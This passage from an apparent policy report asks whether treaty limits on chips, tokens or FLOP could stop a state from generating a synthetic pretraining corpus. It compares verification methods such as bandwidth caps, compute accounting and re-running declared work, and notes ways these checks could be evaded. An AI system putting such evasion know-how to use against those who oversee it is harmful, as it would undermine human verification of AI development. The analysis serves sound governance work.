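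Twenty trillion tokens is probably the wrong target for such text, though. Hugging Face cites 500 billion reasoning tokens that the Chinese developer Z.ai generated for its GLM-4.5 models, and the same slow facility could generate that many in about ten days. Hugging Face also argues that a leading model's reasoning on a few thousand problems can be more valuable than millions of tokens from a weaker model. The number of tokens in a stockpile of this kind of data is therefore a poor measure of how much it would help.

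When source text runs short, the chips can keep running, but the output becomes less useful. Hugging Face made FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens by rewriting a 350-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in four formats. Rewriting the full 1.3-trillion-token collection the same way would yield about 1.8 trillion tokens, which ten thousand H100s running a small generator could write in about a day. To reach 20 trillion tokens, the operator would need eleven times as much source text or about 44 versions of every page. In Yu and Xiong's small-scale tests, however, rewriting the same documents stopped helping after three rounds. For large fleets doing simple rephrasing, good pages are therefore likely to run out long before chip time does.

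The formula also fails when the generator is too large for the hardware. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a model with more than 1.28 trillion parameters does not fit at 8-bit precision, and the 6,890 days in the table would not apply to it. The owner would have to compress the weights further or choose a smaller model. A model that barely fits also runs slowly, as gpt-oss-120b did on a single H100. A large facility can spread each copy over more chips, so the problem mainly affects the small, undeclared fleets.

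## Comparing the rate with limits on a facility's output

None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared appears to limit how many tokens a facility may generate. MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict how chips operate, but those restrictions target training and would do little to slow the generation of a corpus. A cap on total output low enough to slow it meaningfully would also shut down a fairly small chat service. More selective rules look more workable, but inspectors would need to know why a facility is generating text.

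### What the proposals restrict

Under Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body may restrict three features of the chips in a declared facility:

| What inspectors may restrict | Purpose given in the draft |
|---|---|
| Bandwidth and latency (delay) between chips, or between chips and the data center's network | To tell permitted inference from prohibited training |
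| Number or rate of FLOP, or memory bandwidth | To tell permitted inference from prohibited training or other prohibited workloads |
| Numerical precision | To tell AI work from other work |

The Technical Body may also require operators to declare what their chips are doing, and may have some of that work rerun to check the declarations. None of these measures caps the number of tokens a facility can generate.

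Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's tables, five include limits on bandwidth or latency, four include kill switches, and two, both from MIRI, include limits on FLOP rate and precision. No category covers tokens or output, but each category groups many policies, so the tables could omit a minor provision.

The list in Article VII is open-ended, so the Technical Body could try to add a token cap. But the article allows restrictions only "to ensure proper verification", and it is unclear what a token cap would help verify, because the draft does not clearly prohibit generating a corpus.

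Article VI is a better model. It lets the Executive Council limit annual world production of AI chips, so that no state can stockpile enough to shorten its path to superintelligence after withdrawing. Negotiators worried about stockpiles of text could write a similar clause. A numerical limit would also suit a treaty because, as Scher and colleagues note, such limits avoid disputes over wording. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

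### How restrictions on chips would affect a corpus job

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes bandwidth limits as an especially promising way to rule out training. In its example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. That connection can easily carry prompts and replies, but not the gradients (calculated adjustments to a model's parameters) that groups of chips normally have to exchange after every step when they train a model together.

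Sending generated text takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients during distributed training. At benchmark speed, 128 H100s running gpt-oss-120b would write about 783,000 tokens per second. English web text averages 4.79 bytes per token with that model's tokenizer, according to Sirovatka and colleagues, so a connection of 30 megabits per second could carry the output. The gradients for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, take up 800 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and would need two and a half days to cross the same connection. Its developers trained it on at most 134 million tokens per step, which means at least 127,000 steps. At two and a half days per step, the run would take more than 800 years. Better distributed training methods could lower this barrier, and Scher and Thiergart count such methods among the main difficulties for verification.

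The 128 chips could send out 20 trillion tokens through that same connection in about ten months, so a bandwidth limit can block training almost completely without slowing a corpus job.

A limit on memory bandwidth could slow replies to users more than it slows a corpus job. Eight H100s serving Llama 3 70B to 64 users at once could send each user at most 295 tokens per second, and halving the memory bandwidth would reduce that to about 148. The same cut would lower the ceiling for rewriting web pages by only about a fifth, from 5,600 to 4,600 tokens per second per chip, because arithmetic limits that job at full bandwidth. Halving the arithmetic rate instead would halve the ceiling for the rewriting job. The 64 users would wait longer for a reply to start but could then receive it as fast as before.

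A limit on arithmetic is therefore better targeted, but it would have to be severe. The measured systems reached only 3 to 28 percent of their maximum arithmetic rates, so a moderate cut might barely slow them. Ten thousand H100s running a medium generator would need about 55 days to produce 20 trillion usable tokens. Inspectors would have to slow generation 66-fold to extend that to ten years, leaving the facility with the output of about 150 unrestricted H100s.

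Precision limits would help even less. Low precision is enough for inference; gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 4-bit weights. Requiring higher precision would slow the corpus job, but it would slow the chat service too.

### Counting tokens, bytes or arithmetic

A cap of one trillion tokens a year is about 31,700 tokens per second, which five H100s running gpt-oss-120b can generate at benchmark speed. The next table shows what several annual caps would allow. The third row is the annual output of DeepSeek's chat service, extrapolated from figures it published for one day in February 2025. The last column assumes that the facility uses its whole allowance for a corpus and keeps 70 percent of the text.

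| Annual cap on generated tokens | H100s needed to reach it | Connection needed to send it out as English text | Time to keep 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 5 | 1.2 megabits per second | 29 years |
| 10 trillion | 52 | 12 megabits per second | 2.9 years |
| 61 trillion (DeepSeek's service) | 318 | 75 megabits per second | 5.6 months |
| 100 trillion | 518 | 122 megabits per second | 3.4 months |

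Each of these caps applies to a single facility. Ten facilities capped at 1 trillion tokens each could together keep 20 trillion tokens in under three years, so an agreement would also need a cap for each state.

A rule that counts tokens must specify a tokenizer. In a test by Sirovatka and colleagues, a tokenizer that merges words, as Motif's does, needed about 29 percent fewer tokens for the same English text. Counting bytes avoids this problem and treats some very different languages fairly evenly. A Chinese character usually takes three bytes, and the gpt-oss tokenizer averages 1.47 characters per token on Chinese web pages, or about 4.4 bytes per token, which is close to the English figure.

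At 4.79 bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens come to about 96 terabytes of uncompressed text. A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a data center, could send that in 21 hours. The same number of tokens would take about 16 hours if they were reasoning traces, which have fewer bytes per token. To hold a facility to one such corpus a year, inspectors would have to limit its outgoing text to an average of 24 megabits per second, about the speed of a modest home internet connection.

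In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, to make the weights harder to steal. Weights are large and don't need to leave during normal service, but replies do, so a similar limit on outgoing text would have to be loose enough for all the customers' replies. It also would not restrict text that a facility generates and stores on site.

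A cap on arithmetic would be measured in FLOP, the unit MIRI's draft already uses for training. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. The table below gives the totals for four generators. Its last column adds 1.5 prompt tokens for every output token and assumes that the makers discard 30 percent of the output.

| Generator | Active parameters | Writing 1 trillion tokens | Writing 20 trillion tokens | Keeping 20 trillion, with prompts and discarded text |
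|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.4 × 10^21 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.8 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 |

If we ignore prompts, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would let gpt-oss-120b write 100 trillion tokens but DeepSeek-R1 only 13.5 trillion. A cap on arithmetic therefore limits text more tightly when it takes more computation to write. This is an advantage over a token cap, because such text would save a group more time in a breakout. But a cap on arithmetic would barely restrict simple rephrasing, for which small generators seem to be good enough.

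### Whether the rules count generation as training

An agreement that already counted generation toward a model's training compute might not need a separate cap. On a plain reading, MIRI's draft does not count it, with one likely exception. Scher and colleagues define a training run to include reinforcement learning and iterative self-play, in which a model learns from its own attempts. An inspector could reasonably argue that generating those attempts is part of the run. The compute used to generate text with another model a year earlier would still not count.

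The EU does count generation, under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Discarded text counts too. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

The guidelines exclude publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it from other public text. NVIDIA's published Nemotron datasets would therefore add nothing to the total for a model like Motif 3. The guidelines also exclude failed experiments in generating data and the compute used to train the generator.

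For a model trained like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule, these details could decide whether the total exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. If gpt-oss-120b had privately written 20 trillion tokens of its data, with the prompts and discards assumed above, the total would be 10.4 × 10^24, slightly over the threshold. However, the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so such a small excess could be within the accepted error. With DeepSeek-R1 as the generator, the total would be about 15 × 10^24, clearly above the threshold.

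The European method would be much stricter if applied to MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Generating a corpus of 20 trillion tokens with DeepSeek-R1 would use up the whole limit before training began. Generating it with gpt-oss-120b would leave about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train a model with 2.4 billion active parameters once on the full corpus. If generation didn't count toward the limit, the model could have about 8 billion active parameters.

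Erben and colleagues argue against counting the compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic text as training compute. Their main argument is that developers can store such data and use it to train many different models, so producing it is more like building a dataset than training. The compute behind a finished sample also varies, because one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. It can also be impossible to find out. For example, UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train models on preferences between answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed.

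The study would count the computation used to generate data when that generation depends on the current state of the model in training. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11 FLOP, so a count that excluded the search would miss more than 99 percent of the computation.

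If text can be reused, a regulator classifying one model has a reason to leave it out of that model's total. The same fact gives treaty negotiators worried about stockpiles a reason to track the text, because one corpus could help train many models.

MIRI's draft does provide a way to control the use of synthetic text. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques that the Technical Body has approved, and the draft's definition of frontier methods includes data generation. The Technical Body could therefore approve some ways of generating training text and reject others. This would work for declared runs without limiting any facility's output, but it would not protect against a state that had left the agreement.

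### Would a cap that stopped a corpus also stop the service?

The 168 billion output tokens that DeepSeek generated in one day of serving V3 and R1 provide a test. A company's count of tokens "processed" could not be used in the same way unless the company said how many were input.

Suppose negotiators want a facility to need at least ten years to accumulate 20 trillion tokens. If the facility keeps 70% of the tokens it generates, its output would have to be capped at about 2.9 trillion tokens a year. DeepSeek's service would have generated that many in 17 days. Under that cap, the facility could still accumulate a trillion tokens, the smaller target, every six months.

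Counting arithmetic operations instead gives much the same result. DeepSeek's service performed about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP that day on output and uncached input. At that rate, it would have reached 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

A cap could instead grow with the number of chips. DeepSeek averaged 1,070 output tokens per second per chip, so a cap at that level would not restrict a similar service. Under that cap, 10,000 chips could generate enough text in 31 days to keep 20 trillion tokens.

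The objection is therefore correct for any uniform cap on total output. DeepSeek's service was also small. Epoch estimates that OpenAI was using more than 900 times as much computing capacity ten months later, though only about half of OpenAI's capacity that year went to serving models. A company that large would need a far higher cap, which would leave even more room to generate a corpus.

### Rules aimed at the corpus

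A cap based on each facility's own service would be tighter. If inspectors could confirm how much text DeepSeek delivered to its users and allowed 10 percent more, the surplus would be about 6 trillion tokens a year, and accumulating 20 trillion usable tokens would take almost five years. The cap would be less effective for large sites. A service with 10,000 chips and the same output per chip could accumulate 20 trillion usable tokens from its surplus in about ten months. The cap would also depend on inspectors being able to verify that the rest of the text went to users.

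Quotas for individual customers would use another difference: a chat service divides its output among many people, while a corpus job delivers a vast amount to one customer. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so someone chatting nonstop would get about 1.8 million tokens a day. A quota of 10 million tokens a day would therefore affect few individuals. Keeping 20 trillion tokens in a year would take about 7,800 times that quota.

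Some businesses have good reasons to generate billions of tokens, such as translating archives or running coding agents. A quota could trigger a review instead of cutting them off. Such a review requires providers to know who their customers are, and only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include identity checks by compute providers. Quotas also do little when the operator wants the corpus for itself, which is the main concern if the operator is a government.

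Limits on retained text would also apply to the operator. A corpus is useful only if someone keeps it, while a chat service can send out replies without keeping them all. But a year of DeepSeek's replies would fill about 290 terabytes, three times the size of the 20-trillion-token corpus, so the rule would have to cover ordinary conversation logs. Deleting logs protects users' privacy but removes records that inspectors may need. A rule might require operators to keep a random sample and delete the rest after a fixed period.

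The agreement could also require operators to declare the purpose of large jobs. Article VII already provides for declarations of workloads, but declaring that a job is meant to produce a pretraining corpus would have no consequences unless the agreement restricted such jobs. If it did, a false declaration would itself be a violation, and inspectors might find that violation easier to prove than the intended use of the text.

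Re-running a sample of declared work is the usual way to check declarations. An operator states which model processed which prompt, and a verifier repeats the job on trusted hardware and compares the results. If a fraction *f* of the recorded jobs is false and each false record fails the check, a random sample of *n* jobs will reveal at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a tenth of the records are false, 50 checks have a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 1 percent are false, it takes about 300 checks to have a 95 percent chance. This requires little computation, since one H100 at benchmark speed can generate 300 replies of 1,000 tokens in less than a minute.

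But this method only verifies that the declared work took place. A corpus job would pass if the operator accurately declared it as gpt-oss-120b rewriting a given set of pages. Someone would still have to read the prompts and decide what they were for. That should often be easy, because a job like FinePhrase applies the same few instructions to hundreds of millions of web pages.

### Telling a corpus job from other inference

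*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two main tasks. The first is to check declared uses of chips, confirming that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. The second is to rule out undeclared uses, in both known and hidden data centers. The framework is not tied to a particular rule, so it could cover one about synthetic corpora if negotiators could define what inspectors should look for.

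Compute accounting is one way to rule out undeclared use of a known data center. Inspectors estimate how much work the chips could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and check that the remainder is too small for a violation. For a large facility, accounting precise enough to detect a forbidden training run would also detect an undeclared corpus job. With the drafters' assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP of training in 28 hours, or 0.3 percent of a year. With the middle values for utilization and yield, the same chips running gpt-oss-120b would need nine days, or 2.5 percent of a year, to generate enough text to keep 20 trillion tokens. If inspectors had accounted for all but 0.3 percent of the chips' time over a year, the remaining time would be far too short to produce the corpus.

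Accounting for that much of the time will be hard. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power use can reliably identify workloads when a state is trying to deceive inspectors, though temporary access to the operator's code might make it possible. Re-running work requires a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

A corpus job is harder to classify than training, because it is a kind of inference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that future agreements may need to cover inference, and that this would require knowing about every running copy of a model. They see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and then monitoring that data center closely. This could work for a new closed model, but not for gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can already download.

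AI companies already screen inference for some purposes, such as detecting users who want help making biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how comprehensive this screening is. Screening for corpus jobs would be easier in one respect. Inspectors would be looking for a pattern across billions of requests, so they could miss most of them and still find the job, whereas missing even one dangerous answer about weapons can matter.

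Other tools on the list help less. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables show that a 2025 proposal by Harack and colleagues includes bandwidth limits and cryptographic proof of training, but not the re-running of declared work. Proof of training shows how a developer made a model, so it could reveal a synthetic corpus only after someone had trained on it. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitoring declared facilities is sufficient overall, because inspectors can cut the power if doubts remain. But cutting the power is a remedy for a suspected violation, and generating a corpus may not be a violation.

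Another difficulty is that the job may be too small for the methods of Baker and colleagues, who designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Generating enough text with gpt-oss-120b to keep 20 trillion tokens takes the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s for one month, which is at or below the lower end of that range. A corpus of one trillion tokens takes a twentieth as much computation, which is well below the range.

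The technical methods are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around monitoring by chips and attached devices until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work need much less preparation. They also suit this problem better than they suit most others, because the people running a corpus job know what the text is for, which a power meter cannot measure. They work less well when the people involved are few or loyal, and a corpus job may need only a small team.
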